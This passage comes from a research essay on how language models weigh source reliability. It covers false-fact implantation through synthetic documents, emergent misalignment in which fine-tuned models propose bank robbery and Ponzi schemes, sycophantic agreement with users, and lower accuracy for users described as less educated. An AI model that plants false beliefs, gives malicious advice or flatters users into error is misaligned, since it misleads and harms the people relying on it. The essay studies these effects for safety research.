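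With both mechanisms, a source's past reliability can affect how much a model learns from it, even if the model doesn't represent that reliability when it answers. A probe could therefore find no representation of reliability in a model that had learned more from one source than another.

### Formal style and agreement with other documents

Real documents carry no such tags, but style may serve a similar purpose. Li and colleagues found that their Llama 2 model preferred facts from newspaper-style biographies to those from novel-style ones. They also compared other styles, giving each of 1,000 invented people five biographies in one style and five contradictory ones in another. The table shows the percentage of cases in which the model gave the first style's version the higher probability.

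| Styles compared | Average | Birth date | Birthplace | Employer | Subject studied | University |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newspaper and novel | 63.9 | 80.1 | 58.2 | 55.0 | 63.7 | 62.6 |
| Newspaper and social media | 60.7 | 77.6 | 58.5 | 52.5 | 53.7 | 61.3 |
| Scientific report and novel | 61.8 | 75.5 | 53.4 | 60.2 | 62.6 | 57.2 |
| Newspaper and scientific report | 50.3 | 48.3 | 49.1 | 50.3 | 48.5 | 55.5 |
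| Correct and poor spelling | 59.5 | 74.5 | 66.3 | 54.0 | 48.1 | 54.4 |

The preference for formal text was modest except for birth dates. When Li and colleagues rewrote the test sentences in the style of a novel, the model still preferred the newspaper's version 64.8 per cent of the time, so the preference did not depend on the test sentences resembling newspaper text. Larger Pythia models preferred newspapers over social media more strongly. Two Chinese models showed a similar preference in Chinese.

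Formal text may also just be easier to learn from. A newspaper-style biography states a birth date plainly, while a novel-style one puts it in a sentence about a city giving birth to someone destined for fame. Llama 2 learned faster from formal text even when the texts did not conflict. The spelling results are harder to explain this way. In Li and colleagues' example, the misspellings affect words such as "attended" and leave the date and place intact, yet the preference for correctly spelled text was strongest for birth dates and birthplaces.

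In a further experiment, Li and colleagues removed differences in style and attributed conflicting biographies to two groups of invented newspapers. For some of the people described, they added biographies without a source and varied how many agreed with each group. For the others, the training data contained only one biography from each group. When the added biographies supported both groups equally, the model had almost no preference for either group. When most of them agreed with one group, the model also preferred that group's claims about people with no added biographies.

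The model had therefore learned that one group of newspapers tended to agree with other documents. The people described in the claims did not exist, so the claims were neither true nor false, and the model was tracking agreement with the majority. Krasheninnikov and colleagues warn that widespread conspiracy theories or misunderstandings could make unreliable sources look consistent in the same way.

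### Documents that the model recognises as false

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) used synthetic document finetuning to implant false facts in Llama 3.3 70B. For each fact, another language model wrote 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each, such as news articles and textbook passages, that treated the fact as true. The researchers then trained Llama on these documents and an equal number of ordinary web pages.

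Researchers implanted 24 false claims in language models, one at a time. Some concerned plausible events, such as a golfer turning down a new league. Others were subtle technical errors, such as the claim that Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane. The "egregious" claims contradicted basic knowledge, such as the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law. Except for some egregious claims, the trained models mostly gave answers consistent with what they had been taught, used the claims in practical tasks and defended them when another model argued against them.

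To test the effect of credibility, Slocum and colleagues had Claude, Anthropic's model, revise the finished documents. One version attributed the claims to well-known people and institutions, another to believable invented ones, and a third removed all names and affiliations. The three versions were about equally effective. Replacing technical terms with everyday language reduced belief in the claims on some tests but also made the documents more generic, so the reduction may have had nothing to do with authority.

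The researchers then added a disclaimer to every document. A short version said that the document was synthetic and intended to make language models believe something false. A longer version also summarised the false claims and explained what was wrong with them. Both weakened belief in the egregious facts but had little or no effect on belief in the more plausible ones. When asked directly whether the documents were trustworthy, the model easily recognised that they were false. Even without disclaimers, the original Llama rated the documents on most topics as highly artificial.

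One method did prevent the model from internalising the false facts. Slocum and colleagues trained it on conversations that began with a list of the facts, a statement that they were false and an instruction to pretend that they were true. When those instructions were removed after training, the model no longer answered as if the facts were true. The researchers suggest that training had changed how the model plays a role but not its usual answers. This would fit the persona hypothesis, since a model that attributes claims to one speaker need not apply them to another.

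A simpler explanation is that the model stored little because it could copy the false facts from the instructions. Copying is probably not the whole explanation, because the longer disclaimer also summarised the false claims, and training on documents with that disclaimer still implanted the more plausible ones. The instruction to pretend worked less completely when added to ordinary documents than when used in conversations.

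### Why the training experiments disagree

Repetition could explain much of the difference. Li and colleagues gave the two sides equal numbers of documents, so a slight preference could decide between them. Slocum and colleagues used 40,000 documents supporting the false fact and none opposing it, so the only opposition came from what the model had learned in pre-training. When they varied the number of documents, belief usually emerged between 2,000 and 10,000, and at 10,000 it was already high for the more plausible facts.

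Suppose a document from a less credible source had half the normal effect. Training on 40,000 of them would be like training on 20,000 credible ones, which is still more than enough to teach a plausible fact. The experiment could therefore have missed even a large effect of credibility. Such a discount should be easiest to see for the egregious facts, because belief in them kept rising as the number of documents grew. These were also the facts for which disclaimers weakened belief. Repeating the credibility test with about 5,000 documents per fact would show whether using 40,000 had hidden an effect.

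Many weak sources can also justify belief. If a claim is 1.1 times as likely to appear in a document when it is true as when it is false, 100 independent documents multiply the odds that it is true by 1.1¹⁰⁰, or about 14,000. A model that treated the synthetic documents as independent would have good reason to accept their claims, whether or not they named a famous university. But repetition cannot justify the result with disclaimers, because a document that declares its own contents false provides no such support, however often it appears.

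The difference between fine-tuning and pre-training cannot explain the disagreement by itself, because all three groups relied mainly on fine-tuning. But it does limit what their results imply about pre-training, where documents about one disputed claim make up a tiny share of the text and other documents may contradict them. In the experiments of Slocum and colleagues, half of the training documents promoted a single claim. However, Llama 2 must have acquired its preference for formal text before the experiment, because the fine-tuning data contained equal numbers of biographies in each style.

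The cues also differed in how well they had predicted agreement with other text. Krasheninnikov's tags predicted it perfectly in the first stage. A famous institution's name probably predicts it much less well on the web, where dubious articles also cite prestigious universities. A model could rely on sources that have proved consistent and still give little weight to a famous name.

The disclaimers suggest that a model can recognise unreliable text without learning less from it. Recognising that a document is false can limit what the model learns only if that recognition changes the parameter updates during training. Slocum and colleagues do not know whether the model failed to recognise the falsehoods during training or recognised them and learned the claims anyway. Applying a truth probe while the model processes the training documents could help show which happened.

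### Following a prompt without internalising it

A false fact in a prompt can affect a model's answer without the model treating it as its own knowledge. In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) placed false facts in a labelled part of Qwen3-8B's prompt. When the model followed one of these facts, it nearly always cited the prompt as its source. It presented the fact as its own knowledge in only 9 per cent of responses to simple questions.

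The researchers also translated the model's intermediate activations into words. Terms such as "false" and "wrong" appeared more often when the prompt contained a false fact than when it contained none. In a model fine-tuned on 10,000 documents about a false fact, that fact did not produce this increase.

Sutradhar and Roger then trained a model on documents about many different false facts, placing each fact in the labelled part of the prompt before its document. For facts the model had not trained on, the share of responses that presented them as its own knowledge rose to 65 per cent after training on 100 facts and 86 per cent after 10,000. The label had become much like Krasheninnikov's reliable tag, because the document that followed always agreed with the labelled fact. These beliefs were less stable than those implanted by training on a single fact, especially when a user challenged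 them.

### Which source models follow in a prompt

Models favour some kinds of source when documents in a prompt conflict. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open models pairs of tables that disagreed about one detail of an invented person, place, organisation or other entity. They measured how much each answer's probability changed when they attributed the tables to different sources. The sources were also invented, so the models could not rely on the reputation of a real newspaper.

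Overall, the models favoured government agencies over newspapers, and newspapers over individuals and social media users. In 11 of the 13 models, government agencies and newspapers both ranked above individuals and social media users. Every model also favoured a table with any named source over one without a source, and most of the models favoured newspapers with larger circulations and social media accounts with more followers.

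Repetition reversed these preferences. When two social media users supplied identical tables and a government agency supplied a conflicting one, every model favoured the social media version, with an average shift of 34 percentage points. Showing one user's table twice added no new source but still produced a shift of 30 points. Naming both users above a single table produced a shift of only 6 points, and the models still favoured the government. The models responded mainly to repeated text, and hardly at all to the number of users who agreed.

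Telling the models to assess credibility and ignore repetition helped, but usually not enough to restore the original order of preference. Training worked better. Schuster and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma 3 4B to give the same answer with and without repetition, and also instructed it to consider the sources. In a conflict between a government source and an unattributed table, the combination reduced the effect of repetition by 79 per cent and kept 73 per cent of the original preference for the government.

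A model may also follow a bad source because the prompt contains no better one. For *The SMeL Test*, Ahdritz and Kleiman (2025) wrote documents about invented subjects in the styles of several sources, including *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, Reddit, fan fiction and anonymous conspiratorial writing. In one task, the only document with the answer was untrustworthy, and the model had instructions to say "I don't know" if it lacked reliable information. Every model repeated the untrustworthy claim more than 35 per cent of the time, and most repeated it almost every time. The models included OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were among the strongest in mid-2025.

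The models did much better when a reliable document contradicted the unreliable one, which suggests that they could tell the sources apart. When asked directly, they could all identify the better sources. Models that reasoned before answering did best, apparently because they assessed each source in writing and then used that assessment. The models generally did worse on pairs of real news articles, whose styles were more alike.

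### Stated accuracy and track records

In *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026) gave multiple-choice questions to three models with 2 to 4 billion parameters, which reasoned before answering. They added hints to the questions, such as that a professor, a friend or the user's dog thought the answer was C. The professor's hints influenced the models more than the friend's, but the dog's had about as much influence as the friend's.

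To check whether models use stated accuracy correctly, the researchers calculated how much a hint should change an answer. Suppose that a source is right with probability r and otherwise picks one of the three wrong options at random. It names the correct option with probability r and any particular wrong one with probability (1 − r)/3. By Bayes' rule, its hint should change the log-odds of the suggested answer by

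Δ = log(r / ((1 − r)/3)) = log(3r / (1 − r))

In both models tested, a hint made the suggested answer more likely even when the source's stated accuracy was 25 per cent or zero. A source with 25 per cent accuracy is no better than chance, so its hint should have had no effect, and a hint from a less accurate source should have made the suggested answer less likely. Raising the stated accuracy from 5 to 95 per cent should have increased the hint's effect on the log-odds of the suggested answer by 5.89, but the increase was 1.46 in Qwen 3.5 2B and 0.40 in Gemma 4 E2B.

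The models did respond to clearer warnings. A hint from "a malicious actor trying to mislead you" raised the log-odds of the suggested answer by about 0.44, while the dog's hints raised them by at least 2 on average. For an answer that started at 25 per cent, an increase of 0.44 would bring it to about 34 per cent, and an increase of 2 to about 71 per cent. The models could also use negative information, because an answer became less likely when a professor said it was wrong.

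Guo and colleagues suggest that training may have rewarded models for following hints. They trained a small transformer with equal rewards for following an informative source and an uninformative one. It learned to follow both, though it gave more weight to the informative source. This shows that rewards can lead a model to follow an uninformative source, but not that they did so in the three language models.

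Larger models made better use of a detailed record. In *Whom to Trust About the Unseen*, Guan (2026) gave six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, a log of river forecasts by two invented villagers. One had been right in 18 of 20 weeks and the other in 10. Every model gave more credence to a new forecast from the more accurate villager, and the difference ranged from 15.5 to 41.1 points on a 100-point scale. If each forecast has two equally likely outcomes, taking the records at face value would give credences of 90 and 50, a gap of 40 points. The best model came close to this estimate, while others made too little use of the record.

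Guan also tested whether this credibility extended to the villagers' explanations for local events, such as blaming a summer fever on goat pens or on spirits of the burial ground. In five of the six models, a good forecasting record increased belief in the natural explanations but had almost no effect on belief in the spiritual ones. For four of those five, the gap remained when the prompt described a world where people believed in spirits. These models seem to apply a source's record to some subjects and not others, much as Gemma's truth signal changed for claims about chakras but not for general facts.

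## Fine-tuning for honesty and on false answers

If a single variable governs how truthful a model is on every topic, training the model on true answers about one topic should make it more truthful about others, even when the answers contain no facts relevant to those other topics. Learning that blood type has no influence on personality doesn't help a model answer a question about climate, so an improvement there would have to come from something more general. Training on false answers should make the model less truthful across topics. Because the variable would already exist in the model, a few examples should be enough to shift it.

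### True and false answers about unrelated topics

Joshi and colleagues tested this on Alpaca, the model whose activations they had probed. They fine-tuned one copy on true answers to 80 per cent of the TruthfulQA questions and another on false answers, then gave both copies the remaining 164 questions. GPT-judge, a language model trained to grade TruthfulQA answers, scored their answers, and the researchers also rated them by hand. For a second test they used 83 questions about misconceptions from BigBench, a large collection of tests for language models, after removing questions similar to those in TruthfulQA. The table shows the percentage of truthful answers.

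| Fine-tuning data | TruthfulQA, GPT-judge | TruthfulQA, human ratings | BigBench, human ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39 | 32 | 54 |
| True TruthfulQA answers | 74 | 58 | 59 |
| False TruthfulQA answers | 10 | 7 | 31 |
| TriviaQA | 24 | 15 | 45 |
| MS MARCO | 38 | 21 | 49 |

TriviaQA and MS MARCO are ordinary question-answering datasets. Joshi and colleagues included them to check whether training the model to answer questions would make it more truthful, and found that it did not.

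The researchers also left whole groups of categories out of training, such as the one containing conspiracies, superstitions and fairy tales. The model improved on the omitted group almost as much as a model trained on every category. Training on about 160 questions worked as well as training on 650, and training on 40 still produced a substantial gain. Putting 20 examples in the prompt, without any training, also produced a substantial gain, but 10 examples did not.

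The BigBench results are weaker. The gain from true answers was only 5 points, and each figure has a margin of error of about 10 points, so there may have been no gain. The fall to 31 per cent after false answers is much too large for the margin of error to explain. The truthful model has a larger lead over the two control models, which scored lower than the original Alpaca, but those comparisons are uncertain too.

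### A habit of answering "no"

Fine-tuning may have taught the model a habit that happens to suit TruthfulQA. Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that many of its questions contain a false assumption and that "no" is often the right answer. Leaving out a category of questions does not exclude this possibility, because the same pattern could appear in every category.

*Gaming TruthfulQA* (TurnTrout, 2025) showed that a simple decision tree could score 79.6 per cent on the original multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA without seeing the questions. *New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA* introduced a replacement with one true and one false option, matched in format and length where possible.

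Surface cues remained in the new version. In *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier on six features of the new version's answers, including length, hedging and the number of negations. It separated true answers from false ones with 68.9 per cent accuracy, again without the questions. Accuracy fell to 62.5 per cent when the negation count was removed. The paper's project page reports that 25 per cent of true answers open with a negation, compared with 6 per cent of false ones.

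Namjoo and colleagues then trained classifiers on language models' internal representations of the TruthfulQA answers. They tested the classifiers on 131 new pairs with the cues reversed, so that the false answer sounded cautious and negative. Five of the nine classifiers did worse than chance. The one built on Llama 3.2 3B was right 27 per cent of the time, compared with 63 per cent on ordinary factual questions. Training on a smaller set of pairs with balanced cues significantly improved five of the nine.

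Joshi's models wrote their own answers, so they could not score well just by picking the option that sounded right. Opening with "no" is also unlikely to explain the rise to 74 per cent, because only a quarter of the true answers begin that way. But GPT-judge's ratings rose by 35 points and the human ratings by only 26, which suggests that some of the automatic gain came from wording that GPT-judge rates highly. Similarly, the model trained on false answers may have done badly on BigBench because it learned to accept the question's assumption.

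A better test would be to fine-tune a model on the balanced pairs and then ask it about surprising truths, such as whether a day on Mercury lasts longer than a year there. A model that denies claims out of habit would answer incorrectly.

### Wrong advice and broader misconduct

Training on wrong answers can also change a model's behavior in ways that have little to do with factual accuracy. Betley and colleagues found in 2025 that OpenAI's GPT-4o gave malicious answers to unrelated questions after being fine-tuned on insecure code. They called this emergent misalignment.

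*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) showed that bad advice has the same effect. The team generated 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, and used GPT-4o to write correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers. They then fine-tuned GPT-4o on one set of answers and gave it 44 unrelated prompts. They counted a response as misaligned if it showed malicious intent or promoted illegal or unethical acts.

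Both kinds of wrong advice caused broad misalignment, and correct advice did not. When asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on wrong car advice suggested a bank robbery and a Ponzi scheme. In the health data, replacing a quarter of the correct answers with subtly wrong ones was enough to cause mild misalignment. Some examples matter much more than others. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) reports that training on one selected 5 per cent of the bad data produced a misalignment rate of up to 60 per cent, while a different 5 per cent produced 20 per cent.

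Ordinary human mistakes had almost no such effect. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on people's wrong solutions to mathematics problems and on vulnerable code from real projects. Once they excluded models that had started to write incoherently, fewer than 1 per cent of responses were misaligned. Honest mistakes may suggest a careless writer but not a malicious one. Human writing may also differ too much from an assistant's usual replies to have the same effect.

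### Features for satire and sarcasm

Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to find out what had changed inside GPT-4o. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that breaks activations down into many features, each ideally corresponding to one concept. They trained it on activations from pre-training text, then looked for features that became more active after fine-tuning on wrong answers and steered the model along each of these features.

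Of the ten features with the strongest effect on misalignment, the first, which the researchers named the "toxic persona", responded to speech by morally dubious characters. Others responded to long passages of sarcastic bad advice, satire, sarcasm in fan fiction and scathing reviews. Many of the ten stayed active over long stretches of a document without depending on obvious words. An estimate of a document's reliability would behave the same way, so these features directly link fine-tuning on wrong answers to kinds of text that contain falsehoods.

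However, these features do not amount to one variable for truthfulness. Steering along the toxic persona feature made GPT-4o recommend more illegal acts but did not make it less accurate, while steering along the satire feature caused factual errors. Obviously wrong advice activated the feature for sarcasm in fiction, and subtly wrong advice activated one for understatement. Several types of speaker, each unreliable in a different way, would explain these results better than a single scale of reliability. Wang and colleagues selected the ten features for their effect on misalignment, so they could have missed a feature for simple carelessness.

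In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four open models and searched a million web documents for the text that activated them most. Some features responded to stories about villains or accounts of coercion. The sarcasm features responded to pages on many subjects that shared a mocking tone.

Fine-tuning on the human-written documents did not reproduce the effect. Even after the researchers reformatted the documents as replies to a user, the highest misalignment rate was 4.6 per cent, in a model that gave incoherent answers a third of the time. Fine-tuning Gemma 3 27B on new questions and answers that GPT-4o-mini wrote from the same documents raised the rate to 10.4 per cent, compared with 4.0 per cent when GPT-4o-mini used random documents. Vetter and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning attaches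 a persona from pre-training to the assistant's role. Their search shows which documents activate the features but cannot prove that the models learned the features from such documents.

### False answers that a model can recognise

The bad advice in these experiments was harmful as well as false. In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) separated falsehood from harm by fine-tuning Qwen3.6-27B on harmless false answers about mathematics, trivia, cooking and sports. They sorted the answers into five levels of wrongness. In one trivia example, the mildest answer put the Eiffel Tower in Madrid and the most extreme had it floating in the Gulf of Mexico.

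For mathematics, the share of misaligned answers to unrelated questions rose from 4 per cent at the mildest level to over 60 per cent at the most extreme. The fine-tuned models wrote false answers to new questions in the same field, but in multiple-choice tests they still gave the true option a higher probability.

The researchers then trained models on one false fact at a time, using twelve facts from the news. They generated one set of answers by instructing the model to assert the falsehood and never admit that it was false. For a second set, they described a coherent world in which the falsehood was true. They removed these prompts before training, so the model saw only questions and answers. The second set caused less misalignment for 11 of the 12 facts. Among models trained on the first set, misalignment was higher when a truth probe still favored the true fact more strongly. The correlation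 was 0.96, excluding one exceptional fact about Pluto.

These results suggest that sincerity matters as well as accuracy. A model could associate speakers who assert what they know to be false with other misconduct, because they are dishonest, whereas a speaker who describes a different world may only be mistaken. A reliability estimate based only on how often a source is wrong would not distinguish the two.

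Wang and colleagues' findings appear to conflict with this, because training on subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than training on obviously wrong advice. But they classed satirical and absurd responses as incoherent, and models trained on obviously wrong advice gave more such responses.

### Selecting a speaker or learning a policy

In these experiments, fine-tuning may select a speaker that the model can already imitate, or it may teach a policy, a rule for answering that perhaps no author in the training data followed. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes the reason for such broad generalisation as still contested.

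Marks and colleagues describe a version of the first view in which fine-tuning resembles Bayesian updating. Each training answer changes the odds that the speaker is truthful:

new odds = old odds × p(answer | truthful speaker) / p(answer | untruthful speaker)

Suppose a truthful speaker answers questions about superstitions correctly 90 per cent of the time and an untruthful speaker does so 30 per cent of the time. Each true answer then triples the odds that the speaker is truthful, and five true answers multiply them by 243, which would explain why small samples are enough. Small models can also compute both a true and a false answer before giving either, so training might only have to change which one they output.

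The TriviaQA control is harder to explain. If the two speakers answer trivia correctly 90 and 80 per cent of the time, 47 true answers multiply the odds that the more accurate one is speaking by about 243. Joshi and colleagues trained Alpaca on about 650, yet it became less truthful on TruthfulQA. They expected little effect because few people give common false answers to trivia questions. If both speakers were equally good at trivia, the answers would carry no information about who was speaking, but then the score should not have changed. It may have fallen because trivia answers are short and confident, whereas TruthfulQA rewards caution.

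Experiments that change the implied speaker provide better evidence for selection. Marks and colleagues describe work in which the user explicitly asked for insecure code during training. The model trained on the same code but did not become broadly misaligned, because writing bad code on request does not suggest malice. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) identifies a small set of activation directions that exist before fine-tuning and are shared by four unrelated kinds of bad data. Removing these directions throughout fine-tuning reduced broad misalignment from 27.7 per cent to zero. Adding them to the original model raised it to as much as 45.4 per cent.

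If fine-tuning selects a speaker, further fine-tuning should also replace that speaker easily. Wang and colleagues found that training on about 120 examples of secure code almost eliminated the misalignment that insecure code had caused, and a similar amount of correct health advice worked nearly as well. But after further training on health advice alone, the model was still more likely to write insecure code. The original fine-tuning had evidently taught a narrow habit as well as changing the model's general character.

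A model that loses honesty through fine-tuning can regain it just as quickly. *Fine-Tuned LLMs Know They Don't Know* (2025) describes a method that restored performance on honesty benchmarks with 128 honesty examples and no further training. This would be surprising if the earlier fine-tuning had erased the model's ability to be honest.

Other results fit either view. According to *Spilling the Beans* (2025), models trained to admit factual mistakes also became more likely to reveal hidden objectives in very different tests. They might have become more honest in general, or less obedient, because confessing meant breaking an instruction. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) found that ordinary chat examples, included as a control, also produced high honesty scores. Without such a control, researchers could mistake a general effect of chat training for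 an effect of honesty training.

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) gives some support to the policy view. The researchers measured how closely a model's claims followed the information it had, on a scale from 0 to 1. After reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards responses that people prefer, the score fell from 0.575 to 0.269. Training changed the model's claims much more than its internal estimates of the truth, but selecting a speaker who tells customers what they want to hear could have the same result.

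Marks and colleagues think the strict Bayesian view is somewhat too strong. In one of their tests, a user's message said that a coin toss would decide between a task the assistant preferred and one it disliked. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 was asked to continue the user's text, it favoured the result that led to the preferred task, while its base model usually gave both results about equal probability. Post-training had therefore changed predictions about text that the assistant does not write. Marks and colleagues also expect that much longer post-training could teach more behaviour from scratch.

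### Questions that no reliable source has answered

The two views differ most on questions that careful authors have never discussed. Joshi and colleagues say that, under the persona hypothesis, a model cannot extend its truthfulness to contexts where its training data contains no true statements. Suppose that only conspiracy sites have written about a chemical plant. A model imitating a truthful speaker would have to guess what such a speaker would say, perhaps that there is no evidence for the claims. That answer is often sensible, but it would be wrong if the sites happened to be right.

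The prediction depends on which policy the model has learned. A habit of contradicting the question would also produce a denial. A policy of reporting whatever follows from the model's own knowledge could produce a correct answer that nobody had written down. For example, the model could reject the story if shipping records in the training data showed that the plant had never received the chemical.

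A careful human could make the same deduction, so a correct answer would not show whether the model is imitating such a person or reporting its own best estimate. A harder question would require facts from several specialist fields that no single author is likely to know. A model imitating a person should be limited to what that person would plausibly know, while a model reporting its own best estimate would not be. Researchers could test this by inventing facts, spreading the evidence needed to answer across different kinds of document, and then fine-tuning the model for honesty on unrelated topics.

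### Errors that reliable sources share

A model that imitates reliable people can sometimes outperform them. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, trained a transformer on records of chess games, and it sometimes played better than every player in the records. As with the simulated experts of Abreu and colleagues, choosing the most probable move works like a vote among the players, and it helps only if their errors are uncorrelated.

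Suppose five sources are each wrong about 10 per cent of yes-or-no questions. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong less than 1 per cent of the time. If all five make the same mistakes, the majority is wrong 10 per cent of the time, and adding more sources of the same kind does not help. If the sources share a mistake on 4 per cent of questions and err independently on the rest, the majority's error rate approaches 4 per cent as the number of sources grows.

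A model that imitates the most reliable authors would repeat the errors they share. Trained only on medical text from the 1970s, it would probably attribute most stomach ulcers to stress and acid, as careful doctors did before researchers discovered that a bacterium causes many of them. Selecting a more truthful author would not help, because the most respected textbooks contained the mistake. Doing so might even make the model less likely to give weight to a correct claim from an obscure source.

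Joshi's experiment could not detect this problem because its definition of truthful text is based on expert agreement. A model that repeated an error shared by most experts would count as truthful.

Lin and colleagues concluded in 2021 that fine-tuning on objectives other than imitating web text was a more promising way to make models truthful than increasing their size alone. Such training can correct an error that every good source shares only if it uses evidence from outside those sources, like experimental results. This can work when a program can check the outcome. Marks and colleagues point to networks that reached superhuman strength at chess and Go without imitating human games. Claims about medicine or history are much harder to check, and people who rate a model's answers may share the sources' mistake.

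## Sycophancy and the inferred speaker

When a user makes a mistake, a chat model may go along with it instead of correcting it, and two accounts try to explain why. According to the continuation account, the model treats the user's words as evidence about what kind of document it is continuing, and answers as accurately as such documents usually do. According to the approval account, people who rated the model's replies preferred agreement, and training on their ratings made agreement more likely.

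The continuation account applies the reliability hypothesis to conversations, but the user and the assistant are different speakers. A mistaken question often draws a correction on a medical forum, while the same question draws agreement on a conspiracy site. The continuation account therefore works only if the user's mistake lowers the model's estimate of how reliable the whole conversation is, including the assistant's replies.

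### Where the predictions differ

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse training that maximises a reward while keeping the model close to its starting point. The ideal result is

p(reply | prompt) ∝ p₀(reply | prompt) × exp(β × reward)

where p₀ is the base model's probability and β is the strength of the training. Suppose that the reward includes a bonus b for agreeing with the user. The odds of agreement are then multiplied by exp(βb). If the user has stated no view, no answer earns the bonus and accuracy stays the same.

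On the continuation account, the model averages over the types of speaker s that might have produced the text:

p(reply | prompt) = Σ p(s | prompt) × p(reply | s)

A clumsy sentence or a mention of leaving school early can change the model's inference about the speaker, p(s | prompt), even if the user has stated no view. The model should then answer less accurately, and base models should show this effect even though they haven't been trained to win approval.

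The model's agreement with the user is not enough to distinguish between the accounts, because a source that states a falsehood is likely to repeat it. The probabilities the model gives to the other wrong answers are more informative. For example, a model might give the correct answer to a four-option question a probability of 70 per cent and each wrong answer 10 per cent, before the user names one of the wrong answers. The table compares a bonus that multiplies the odds of the named answer by 11 with a fall in general accuracy of the same size.

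| | Correct option | Option the user named | Each other wrong option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the user's claim | 70% | 10% | 10% |
| Bonus for agreement | 35% | 55% | 5% |
| Lower general accuracy | 35% | 22% | 22% |

With the bonus, the correct option is still seven times as likely as a wrong option that nobody mentioned, but with lower general accuracy it is only 1.6 times as likely.

Guo and colleagues' experiment with hints from professors, friends and dogs allows this comparison. A formula that changed only the weight of the hinted answer accounted for 95 to 99 per cent of the difference between the models' answers with and without a hint. The hints therefore did not make the models generally less accurate. The same pattern would appear if the models treated the hint as evidence about the answer, but they made poor use of a source's stated accuracy, which counts against that explanation.

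The accounts can also be combined. In Shapira and colleagues' formula, training amplifies agreement that the base model already produces. Multiplying the odds by 11 raises a 10 per cent chance of agreement to 55 per cent, but a 0.1 per cent chance to only about 1 per cent.

### Users described as less educated

The best-known evidence for the continuation account comes from Perez and colleagues, who in 2022 placed descriptions of "very educated" and "very uneducated" users before TruthfulQA questions. The models answered less accurately when the user was described as uneducated. *AI Deception* (2023) explains this as imitation, with models giving textbook-quality answers to prompts that read like a textbook and worse answers to prompts full of typos. But Perez and colleagues did not report the models' accuracy without a description, so the gap might partly reflect the "very educated" description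 improving answers.

In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) added a baseline with no user biography. They asked GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 8B multiple-choice questions, either alone or after a short biography of the user that stated no view on the answer. On TruthfulQA, all three models were significantly less accurate for less educated users than with no biography. On school science questions, the drop was clear for Claude, smaller for Llama and not significant for GPT-4. The largest drops were for users who were both less educated and non-native speakers of English.

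Some of Claude's drop came from refusals, which counted against accuracy. Claude refused almost 11 per cent of questions from less educated foreign users, compared with 3.6 per cent of questions with no user biography. In some refusals it told users that the subject seemed beyond their experience, which looks more like a judgement about the audience than a continuation of an unreliable document. Other replies imitated broken English, which might be the model continuing the text in the user's voice or repeating a stereotype.

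An attempt to replicate the effect failed. Vaugrante, Niepert and Hagendorff (2024), in *A Looming Replication Crisis in Evaluating Behavior in Language Models?*, tested six models, including Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4o, on 750 hand-checked reasoning problems. Average accuracy fell by about 1 per cent when the user's biography was included, whether it described an educated or an uneducated person, and was 0.1 per cent higher for the uneducated users. Neither difference was significant.

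The choice of questions may explain the disagreement. A model may associate the misconceptions in TruthfulQA with less educated speakers. But less educated people would presumably also make more mistakes on arithmetic and science problems, so a general estimate of the speaker's accuracy should have had some effect on the answers to those problems too. The models could reason before answering, which may also have kept that estimate from affecting their answers.

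Later studies varied the user in other ways. *Who's Asking?* (2025) describes factual errors when users disclosed details about themselves, even after a basic mitigation. *Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks* (2025) rewrote questions in several dialects of English. On general-knowledge questions that models had answered correctly in standard English, accuracy fell by 7 to 20 percentage points in Singaporean English and African American English. The models may simply have understood the unfamiliar wording less well, as with the typos that weakened truth probes. Biographies avoid this problem because the question stays the same.

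Even a reliable effect of education would not show that models learned it from their training documents. Poole-Dayan and colleagues point out that raters who know little about a subject may reward answers that confirm their mistakes, so approval training could teach a model to be less accurate for users who resemble those raters. A test on base models would be decisive, but neither the original biography experiment nor the attempted replication compared a base model with its chat version. The results also come from models more than two years old.

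### Which stage of training adds agreement

Human ratings provide the first evidence for the approval account. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) summarises work by Sharma and colleagues, who found that human raters of Anthropic's training data were more likely to prefer responses that matched the user's beliefs. Training against a model of those preferences sometimes increased agreement with the user but reduced truthfulness. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update because it had become too flattering. Shapira and colleagues also found that learned rewards often favour agreement, and that the size of this bias predicts whether a model becomes more sycophantic.

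If approval is the main cause of sycophancy, most of the increase should come during preference training, when a model learns from pairs of better and worse replies. This stage follows supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example replies. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) checked this in three open models whose developers had released a copy after each stage. The table shows sycophancy scores in per cent on three tests: abandoning a correct answer under pressure, agreeing with a stated opinion (where 50 is neutral), and flattering or indulging a user who asks for advice.

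| Test | Model | Base | Supervised | Preference | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abandoned answers | SmolLM3 3B | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| | OLMo 3 7B | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Stated opinions | SmolLM3 3B | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
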